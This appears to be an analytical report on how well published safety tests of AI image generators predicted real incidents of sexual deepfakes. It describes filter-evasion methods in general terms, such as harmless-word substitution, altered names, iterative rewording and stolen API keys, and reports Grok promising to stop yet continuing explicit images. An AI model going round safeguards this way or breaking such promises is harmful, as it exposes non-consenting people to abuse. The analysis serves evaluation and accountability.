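In a typical test, the developer collects prompts meant to draw out forbidden images, runs them through the system, and has people or software judge whether each result breaks the rules. The score depends heavily on the prompts. Crude requests are easy to recognise, so a test full of them makes filters look effective. The score also depends on the rules, because a picture that the developer's policy allows counts as safe even if the person in it never agreed to be depicted.

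### Early results for DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reported separate tests for sexual content and public figures. For sexual content, OpenAI trained an output filter to recognise "racy" images, meaning ones that could contain nudity or sexual material. Early versions often missed images in which only a small area was racy, so OpenAI made training examples by pasting a racy image over a fifth of a harmless one. It also pasted harmless patches into other images so that the filter would not simply learn to detect pasting.

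The first version of the filter caught one of 64 difficult images, and the final version caught 50. Recall on images from an early trial with users rose from 73.5% to 93.9%. On another set, the final version wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless images, down from 22.3%.

The card also gives a rate of 0.7% for racy images, measured on harmless prompts that tended to produce suggestive pictures by accident. OpenAI gave no such rate for deliberate attempts to get sexual images, but it reported that testers could get them from early versions by using harmless words for the forbidden content. It described this as a weakness of prompt filters.

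To test how often DALL·E 3 depicted public figures, OpenAI used 500 prompts written by GPT-4. An early version showed a public figure in 2.5% of the resulting images, and the launch version in none. OpenAI then tried 500 prompts from the user trial that it knew were likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% did so. Since 0.7% of 500 is 3.5, OpenAI may have counted images, with some prompts producing several. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts, the image system refused another 29.0%, and the rest produced images without a public figure. A service that used DALL·E 3 without ChatGPT would not have had ChatGPT's refusals.

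OpenAI reported no test that combined the two risks, so the card has no figure for sexual images of real people.

In March 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator on three sets of prompts. The first came from red teamers, outside testers it had asked to break the safeguards. The second was generated by software, and the third reflected real use. OpenAI measured how often the generator produced prohibited images and how often it refused acceptable requests. The table shows the results with all the safeguards on, converted from success rates into failure rates.

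| Prompts | Forbidden image produced | Acceptable request refused |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers, all categories | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Software, all categories | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios, all categories | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| Outside testers, erotic content | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Software, erotic content | 0.8% | 14.1% |

The system was worst at stopping forbidden images on the prompts closest to real use, where it also almost never refused acceptable requests. OpenAI did not explain this, but one likely reason is that people trying to break a filter write more obviously suspicious prompts than ordinary users do. OpenAI drew the real-world examples from its safety categories, so 6.8% is presumably not the share of all ChatGPT images that broke the rules.

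On the outside testers' erotic prompts, letting the chat model refuse requests cut the rate of forbidden images from 2.9% to 2.1% but raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 8.8% to 11.6%.

OpenAI gives the number of examples (364 and 927 for the two erotic sets), but these percentages can't easily be converted into counts. For another category with 25 examples, it reports a safety score of 0.999, although a single failure would have lowered the score to 0.96. OpenAI therefore probably averaged something finer than one pass or fail per example.

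OpenAI wrote that it had stronger safeguards against non-consensual intimate imagery and sexual deepfakes, but its scores for erotic content do not separate real people from imaginary ones. Its only detailed result on photographs of people concerned age. A classifier that checks whether an uploaded picture shows a child identified 97% of 1,113 photorealistic images of children, missing about 33. It correctly identified only 77.6% of adults because it treated doubtful cases as children.

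### One result, two percentages

OpenAI used a different method for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. It generated images from prompts designed to produce forbidden content. Grading software judged each image ten times and took the consensus. OpenAI then worked out which of the forbidden images its filters would have caught.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
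| Forbidden images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the output filter | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the prompt filter | 60 | 49 |
| Caught in total | 658 | 406 |
| Missed | 27 | 58 |
| Recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe-output rate | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, the filters caught 658 of 685 forbidden images, which is a recall of 96.1%. The 27 they missed are 3.9% of the forbidden images but only 0.87% of the 3,112 attempts. The two figures are linked by a simple formula:

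unsafe-output rate = share of attempts that produce a forbidden image × (1 − recall)

The attacks produced a forbidden image 22.0% of the time, and the filters missed 3.9% of those images, so about 0.87% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI also reports this result as 99.1% "safe output". The filters missed about one forbidden image in 25, yet more than 99% of attacks failed, because the first figure counts only forbidden images and the second counts all attacks.

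The prompt filter caught 77% of all the forbidden images, but only 69% of those the output filter had missed (60 of 87). Twenty-seven images got past both filters, compared with about 20 if their errors had been independent, so the filters were slightly prone to missing the same images. But without the prompt filter, 87 would have got through, more than three times as many.

The filters had lower recall in thinking mode, but the unsafe-output rate was about the same. Thinking mode often turns a forbidden request into a harmless picture, so it made forbidden images in only 6.7% of attempts. The filters missed 12.5% of those images, a larger share than in the other mode, for an unsafe-output rate of about 0.84% (0.067 × 0.125). The difference between that and the other mode's 0.87% is far too small to be meaningful.

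OpenAI does not explain why recall fell. The most likely reason is that thinking mode deals with the blatant requests itself, leaving the filters with the hard cases. The results fit this explanation, since the prompt filter's recall fell from 77% to 48%, while the output filter's fell only from 87% to 77%.

The unsafe-output rate better summarizes how the whole system handled these particular prompts. Recall matters more if someone finds a wording that makes the model produce a forbidden image nearly every time, because only the filters can then block the image. At the recall measured in this test, the filters would miss about 4% of such images in standard mode and about 12% in thinking mode. The true figures could be much higher, because a wording that works on the model may also get past the prompt filter.

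In the April card, OpenAI did not break the results down by category, so readers can't tell how many of the 27 missed images were sexual. It also gave no rate for wrongful refusals, though it had given one in 2025. A developer can raise recall by blocking more images, so a recall figure is hard to judge without knowing how many acceptable images the filters would also block.

### Images 2.5 and a difference of three images

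The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 includes results by category. OpenAI tested two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on the same prompts.

| Share of prompts that ended with a forbidden image shown | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Other (includes depictions of real people) | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
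| All categories | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

Sunburst's rate for sexual content was a quarter of its predecessor's, but the number of prompts was probably small. OpenAI did not publish it. All nine percentages in the sexual category fit a set of 193 prompts, in which case 0.52% is one image, 1.04% is two and 2.07% is four.

This is an inference, and any multiple of 193 would give the same percentages. But the possibilities are narrowed by OpenAI's use of McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts where their results differed. OpenAI reports that no difference in unsafe-output rate was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 579 prompts, the counts would be three and twelve, which would have been a significant difference. The set therefore probably had 193 prompts, or possibly 386, with counts of two and eight.

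If the counts were one and four, the two models gave different results on either three or five prompts. Two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large about 25% of the time with three differing prompts and 38% of the time with five. Sunburst may well be safer than Images 2.0 on sexual content, but this test is too small to show it.

With only one failure in 193, the true failure rate on prompts of this kind is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval extends to just under 3%, more than five times the published figure. For Images 2.0, which had four failures, the interval is about 0.6% to 5.2%.

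OpenAI also relied on its filters far more for sexual prompts than for other kinds. Sunburst made a harmless picture in response to only 10.4% of the sexual prompts, compared with 77.0% of prompts across all categories. The filters blocked nearly all the remaining sexual prompts. If they failed on a new kind of sexual request, the model's own behaviour would apparently offer little protection.

OpenAI again gives no separate figure for real people. It puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in the "Other" category, along with material such as religious satire and jailbreak attempts. OpenAI does not explain in the card whether it counted sexual deepfakes under "Other" or under sexual content.

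In this test, Images 2.5 had an unsafe-output rate of 1.09%, slightly better than the 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts, though the difference could be chance. Images 2.0's rate in April was 0.87%, so comparing only the headline figures in the two cards would make Images 2.5 look less safe than its predecessor.

OpenAI does not explain the higher rate for Images 2.0. It may have used harder prompts, used a stricter grader or configured the safeguards differently. However, it may have reused the 3,112 prompts from April, in which case the prompts would not explain the increase. The overall percentages match 34, 44 and 51 failures out of 3,112, and only about 3% of set sizes near 3,000 would fit all three. OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors.

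### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

A user can keep trying after a refusal. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as in the conflicting tests of Grok.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52% (Images 2.5 Sunburst, sexual content) | 5% | 41% | 93% |
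| 0.87% (Images 2.0, April test) | 8% | 58% | 99% |
| 2.07% (Images 2.0, sexual content) | 19% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

At Sunburst's rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 41% chance of getting at least one forbidden image, compared with about 88% at the rate for Images 2.0. A hundred attempts is not many for people who hold daily contests to beat filters, as 4chan users did in January 2024.

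Repetition also increases the uncertainty from the original test. With one failure in 193 prompts, the 95% range for the true failure rate runs from about 0.01% to just under 3%. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to about 94%, with 41% as the central estimate.

Real attempts are also not independent. The 0.52% rate is an average over many prompts. Every prompt might work once in 193 tries, or one prompt in 193 might work every time and the others never, in which case repeating one of the others would always fail. If a user picks a test prompt at random and repeats it, the formula gives the highest possible chance of success, and the true chance is lower if some prompts work more often than others.

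OpenAI probably has the data to determine which explanation is more accurate. It ran the April prompts more than once to collect enough forbidden images in thinking mode, so it could check whether the same prompts kept failing. The card does not include that information.

However, people who want a forbidden picture usually change the wording after each refusal, as the group that used stolen Azure keys did, and a user who learns from refusals can succeed much more often than the formula suggests. They also share prompts that work. If one prompt in 193 succeeds every time, one person can find it and post it on a forum, and everyone who reads the post then has a success rate close to 100%.

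The user's chances fall if the provider notices a long run of blocked requests and closes the account, or fixes the gap before the user finds it. The 41% is therefore best read as an illustration of how quickly small rates add up, not as a forecast for any particular user.

### What Google, Microsoft and xAI publish

Google DeepMind publishes a model card for each of its main image models, which it markets as Nano Banana. The *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) describe safety testing in nearly the same words. Google runs automated and human evaluations during development, has specialist teams attack the model, and has people outside the development team assess it. The cards list sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material among the things Google's policies are meant to prevent, but they give no results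 from any of these safety tests.

The cards are much more exact about image quality. The Flash-Lite card has 13 comparisons with other models, including OpenAI's and xAI's, on tasks such as editing characters and text. Each result is an Elo score, a rating based on people's choices between two pictures, with a margin of error. Google clearly has safety measurements too, since it writes that it is refining its automated evaluations to reduce false positives and false negatives.

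The Flash Image card refers readers to the underlying model's card for more on safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports some safety scores, but as changes from an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score for text answers to text prompts changed by 3.1 percentage points. Without the earlier model's score, readers cannot tell how often the newer model fails, and a text score is poor evidence about images. In the *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for a newer model that makes video, Google DeepMind promised to share evaluations of the model's capabilities, including image generation, when it reached developers. The card did not mention safety scores.

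Microsoft, whose Designer and Azure services used OpenAI's DALL·E models in the earlier incidents, now has its own image models. Its *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (March 2026) describes the testing in more detail than Google's cards do. The company's red team attacked the model in eight categories of harm, using methods that ranged from plain requests to advanced techniques. The developers fixed the problems the team found, and the team attacked the model again. After several rounds, the number of findings "decreased significantly", and the remaining ones generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce.

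"Significantly" could mean a fall from 100 findings to 50 or from 100 to 2. The number of findings also depends on how long the red team looked, so even an exact count would not be a failure rate. The remark about effort may be more informative, because it suggests that plain requests mostly no longer worked.

In June, Microsoft released a version that could edit uploaded pictures as well as generate new ones, and offered it in OneDrive for editing personal photos. Safety results would have been especially valuable for this version because photo editing is the feature behind most of the Grok images. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026) describes the same cycle of attack and repair but leaves out the outcome, as does its *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro Model Card* (2026) from July. In September, Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) reported safety "broadly consistent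 with the prior model version". Microsoft published scores for the quality of its portraits, but the cards for the 2.5 models contain no safety results to compare this with.

Without any published failure rates, outsiders can't tell whether a new model is safer than the last one. There is still a reasonable case for caution about publishing them. Each company chooses its own prompts and applies its own rules, so rates from different companies can't be compared, though the press would probably compare them anyway. Even one model can get quite different scores, as Images 2.0 did in OpenAI's two results. But a company can explain these limits, as OpenAI does, and an attacker can't learn from a failure rate which wording to use.

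No safety card for xAI's Grok Imagine is easy to find, though one may exist. When the "spicy" mode appeared in August 2025, PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) described a generator that lacked many guardrails and "actively celebrates their omission". Any unsafe-output rate for Grok would need careful interpretation, because xAI's rules on nudity are looser than OpenAI's.

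## Did the published tests predict the failures?

A published test could have predicted a failure by identifying the method people later used or by giving a roughly accurate failure rate. The table matches ten of the incidents with what the provider, or the maker of its image model, had published beforehand. For Grok, the closest thing to a safety figure was in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025), which describes a test of whether the chatbot refuses to help with serious crimes.

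| Service | Published beforehand | What failed | Did the test cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Designer, January 2024 | DALL·E 3 card: public figures in 0% to 0.7% of results, depending on the prompts | Altered names and indirect wording | Partly; no figure for sexual images of real people |
| Azure OpenAI Service, July 2024 | The same card | Stolen keys, then reworded prompts | Rewording partly, stolen keys not at all |
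| Grok on X, May 2025 | No image test that is easy to find | Plain requests to edit photographs | No |
| Meta AI, August 2025 | No failure rate that is easy to find | Plain requests to celebrity chatbots | No |
| Gemini, December 2025 | Model card that describes tests but gives no results | Clothed photographs turned into bikini pictures | Unknown |
| ChatGPT, December 2025 | GPT-4o card: forbidden images for 0.8% to 2.1% of erotic prompts | Clothed photographs turned into bikini pictures | Probably not; OpenAI's rules seem to have allowed many such pictures |
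| Grok on X, December 2025 | xAI: refusal test, "low risk for malicious use" | Plain requests to edit photographs | No |
| ChatGPT, January 2026 | The same GPT-4o card | Nude deepfakes of real people | Partly; real people not counted separately |
| Grok's app and website, January 2026 | X's announcement of a block, without a test | The same kind of edits, away from the public account | No |
| ChatGPT, May 2026 | Images 2.0 card: about 0.9% of attacks succeeded | An innocent-looking prompt that produced violent and sexualised images | Partly; no results by category |

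None of these documents gave a failure rate for the failures that occurred. The DALL·E 3 card came closest to a prediction, because it mentioned the trick of using harmless words, which 4chan users tried on Designer a few months later. A careful reader could have expected the method, but could not have estimated from the card's percentages how well it would work.

### Revealing clothes, photographs and long conversations

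When WIRED reported in December 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to edit pictures of clothed women to show them in bikinis, OpenAI's most detailed figures on sexual images were for "erotic content". A bikini picture probably did not count as erotic, so ChatGPT could have scored perfectly on the erotic content test and still made these pictures. The harm came from the lack of consent, which none of the developers' published scores measures.

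A developer could still test for this without deciding what its policy should be. It could take photographs of clothed adults who have agreed to take part, ask the system to show them in more revealing clothes, and publish how often it does so. Readers could then judge for themselves whether such edits are harmful. Reuters reporters ran roughly this test with pictures of themselves.

xAI's refusal test for Grok includes requests about creating or distributing child sexual abuse material, but it seems to measure the chatbot's written replies rather than the images produced. When users on X replied to somebody's photograph and asked for a change of clothes, the request looked like an ordinary edit, and a separate image model made the picture. xAI wrote the model card for a language model and may never have meant "low risk" to cover images. It also claimed only that its safeguards removed "a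 majority of the risk".

The test is also limited to single requests, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), and a second model grades whether Grok helped or refused. Ashley St. Clair, who is suing xAI, described a longer exchange in PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*. She said that Grok acknowledged her lack of consent, promised to stop, and then kept making more explicit pictures. A test that grades one reply would presumably have scored that promise as a refusal.

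xAI published the Grok 4.20 card in April 2026, three months after the scandal, and reused the refusal test from Grok 4. Keeping an old test is sensible if the aim is to compare versions. It is a poor way to find out whether the company has fixed a problem that the test missed. In September, Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, relayed a New York Times report that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found Grok still generating banned content.

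### Other ways into the same model

OpenAI's test results for DALL·E 3 on public figures included ChatGPT's refusals, but the people who misused Azure faced Microsoft's filters instead of ChatGPT. Nobody could therefore have predicted from OpenAI's results how the Azure version would perform.

An image test cannot measure how carefully customers protect their passwords, so it should not be faulted for missing the stolen keys. But theft makes a low failure rate less reassuring. If a provider closes an account after a dozen blocked requests, a failure rate of 1% per attempt gives most abusers little chance, but someone with a supply of other people's keys can carry on for weeks. A developer could make its rate more informative by also reporting how many blocked attempts an account usually gets before anyone acts.

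Grok had the same problem in January 2026 without any theft. X announced its block for the Grok account on X, but the app and website kept looser limits on sexual images. *Grok and @grok on X*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, covers all three. Its testers used accounts set up as teenagers' and found the X account more tolerant of abuse and stereotypes than the app. AI Forensics, however, had found the app and website far more sexually explicit than the X account. A test of one version is a poor guide to the others, and which one looks safer depends on the kind of harm.

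Common Sense Media also found on 15 January, the day after X's announcement, that it was still fairly easy to get revealing deepfakes from Grok with a free account. It gave no success rate, so the finding can't be compared with Reuters' figures. X published no test with its announcement, so outsiders had to find out for themselves what the block covered.

### Fixed prompts and people who adapt

Microsoft Designer, which used DALL·E 3, shows the weakness of testing with a fixed list of prompts. The launch version of DALL·E 3 had a perfect score on OpenAI's main test of public figures. But the 4chan users who competed to beat image filters dropped prompts that failed, varied those that nearly worked and shared the results. A list written in advance contains few of the prompts that such a search would find.

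OpenAI used human attackers to test GPT-4o, which is better than testing without them. But they attacked the system before launch, and users can keep looking for ways around its safeguards for months afterwards. Mindgard's researchers said they got around OpenAI's 2026 fix with small changes to the prompt. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy researcher, told PBS that users are very creative in getting around guardrails, even when a company is acting in good faith.

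Since 2023, academic researchers have also bypassed the filters of hosted image services, mostly by searching for wordings that the filters miss. Their tests largely predicted how people got around the filters on Designer and Azure, because altered wording was central to both. The tests were much less useful for Grok, where most users on X seem to have simply asked for what they wanted. A study of how to defeat a filter assumes that the filter is meant to block the request. In 2025, a paper showing that a service granted plain requests would have been a more valuable warning, though less interesting as research.

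### What xAI and X had disclosed before December 2025

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models graded xAI's openness about Grok 3, a model from February 2025, on 100 points of disclosure. The *xAI Transparency Report* gives the company zeros for publishing risk evaluations, showing that its safeguards work, disclosing usage figures, disclosing statistics on enforcing its own rules, and having a clear procedure for outsiders to report flaws in the model.

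xAI did get credit for having rules. They banned depicting people "in a pornographic manner", and the company said it enforced them with automated classifiers and some staff review. It had also drafted a risk framework that mentioned filters on prompts and outputs, but the examples concerned weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, and the draft applied only to future models. A zero from Stanford CRFM means that xAI had not published something. It does not show that xAI had not done the work.

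xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*) and had published a model card for it by September. Between those dates it launched the image generator Grok Imagine. PetaPixel noted that the tool generally allowed pictures of real people, including celebrities, with what appeared to be some extra restrictions. That observation was a better guide to the following winter's failures than anything in xAI's own model cards.

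The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) separately required X to look for such risks and report on them every year. X had published three reports by December 2025, beginning with *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023). In its *TIUC DSA SRA Report 2024* (2024), X concluded that its controls reduced most risks to low or medium, and it repeated that conclusion word for word a year later. According to Vergnolle, none of the three reports mentioned or assessed Grok.

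The third report, by X (2025), covers July 2024 to June 2025. For each risk, the company scored how likely and how severe the harm would be without any controls, and multiplied the result by a score for the strength of its controls. The outcome for two of the relevant risks was as follows:

| Risk | Before controls | X's grade for its controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of child sexual abuse material | High | "Managed" | Low |
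| Gender-based violence, including non-consensual nudity | High | "Defined", a weaker grade | Medium |

X rated both risks high before accounting for its controls, so the difference between low and medium came entirely from how well it thought those controls worked. The same report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area". X rated that risk low because it trusted its defences, which doesn't mean the problem was rare.

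Those defences probably did not apply to Grok, because many of them rely on hash matching. X's main new measure against non-consensual nudity was a link to StopNCII, a service that shares digital fingerprints of intimate pictures so that platforms can block copies. A picture Grok has just made is not a copy of anything on file, so hash matching would not catch it. The most accurate forecast in the report was probably X's admission that it had "no proactive enforcement" for non-consensual nudity, which in practice left victims to find the pictures and report them.

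X judged the reach of each harm partly by counting users' reports from the previous year, which can reveal little about a new feature. Yet 404 Media had reported the clothing edits in May 2025, a clear warning within the year covered. X acknowledged that "a few incidents" had shown how AI tools might increase gender-based violence. However, it described the danger as content that people might create and then spread on X, and did not discuss its own chatbot as the source.

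X did not fully correct this after the scandal. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that, in its latest report, X acknowledges that AI features can make synthetic intimate imagery cheaper to produce but treats such imagery mostly as a risk from content made outside X.

Press accounts of understaffing suggest the same thing, but most were published too late to count as predictions. In *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* (CNN, January 2026), Gold cites a November report by The Information that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on safety. The Information also reported that X staff feared Grok's image tool could spread illegal or harmful pictures. In the weeks before the surge, Musk complained at a meeting about restrictions on Grok Imagine, and at around the same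 time three members of xAI's already small safety team publicly announced their departures.

Gold's sources later said that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. If so, X's "managed" grade can hardly have described the Grok account. Vergnolle cites a February 2026 Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes an anonymous former employee who told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". This is one person's view and an exaggeration, since Grok did refuse some requests. The team's size is firmer evidence, but outsiders did not know it in December.

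A lack of published tests does not reliably predict failure by itself. Google also published no results from its image safety tests, and Gemini had nothing comparable to the abuse of Grok that winter. Grok combined the lack of published tests with a permissive policy and a way to post an edit under a stranger's photograph without pressing a button. Someone who knew all this in August 2025 could have predicted the abuse, though probably not millions of images in nine days.

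### In defence of laboratory figures

OpenAI does not offer its figures as forecasts, and its September 2026 system card, *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, states that they do not represent ordinary traffic. Their main use is to compare versions of a system on the same prompts, which a test can do well even if users never type anything like those prompts. OpenAI also runs several separate evaluations for risks involving minors, so its headline rate reflects only part of its testing.

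A list of public incidents is also a biased way to judge tests, because it leaves out flaws that developers found and repaired before launch. The ten cases in the table all involve flaws that the company either missed in testing or chose to allow. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other incidents testing prevented.

Reuters' results give some support to this defence, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused requests that Grok granted. Careful testing may be part of the reason. But Google's system also refused, and it had no published results, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether *publishing* figures helps. The companies' policies could also explain the difference. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that guardrails slow a service down, need more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Companies can run the same tests and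 disagree about whether the benefits of guardrails justify these drawbacks.

This defence is reasonable for comparing versions. It fails when a company or a reader treats a low failure rate as evidence that abuse will be rare, because the number of abusive images also depends on how many attempts people make. Suppose one service fails on 2% of 10,000 abusive requests a week, while another fails on 1% of a million. The second has the better test score but produces 10,000 abusive images a week, against 200 from the first. Laboratory tests measure only the failure rate, and the design of the product strongly affects the number of attempts.

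### Data for a real test of prediction

To find out whether laboratory figures predict failures in public use, a provider would have to publish a rate before launch and then measure the same rate in its production logs, which record what users requested and received. The most useful measurements would be the number of requests for sexualised pictures of real people and the share that succeeded, reported separately for uploaded photographs and text prompts, and for each app, website and API. The provider should count revealing clothing as well as nudity, whatever its rules allow.

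Measuring rare violations requires large samples. If one image in 100,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of a million images will contain about ten violations, with a margin of error of about six either way. Narrowing the margin to a fifth of the rate would take about 100 violations, or ten million images. That is only a quarter of one percent of the 4 billion images OpenAI's products make each week, but far too many to check by hand. Software would have to sort them first, and staff would check what it flagged and a random sample of the rest. Judging whether the people pictured had consented would still involve some guesswork. Even so, a count of requests to undress people in uploaded photographs would be a much better measure than the number of complaints, which misses every picture the victim never sees.

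With such data for several versions, anyone could check whether the version with the lower laboratory rate was also abused less in practice. OpenAI already has laboratory rates for three models on the same prompts. The data could also show whether the tests work better for some routes than for others, which the ten public incidents are too few to show.

European law may eventually produce some of this. In 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as large enough for the DSA's extra duties, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. OpenAI will therefore have to assess the service's risks and have an outside auditor check its work. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that consistent and reliable metrics would considerably strengthen such assessments.

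X's example suggests that a duty to report is not enough to get enforcement counts published. Most of them are missing from the published text of its 2025 report. X's auditor could not verify that the company had kept the documents behind its risk assessments, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). An auditor with access to the logs could check an abuse rate without publishing any prompts or pictures, if the company had kept the records.
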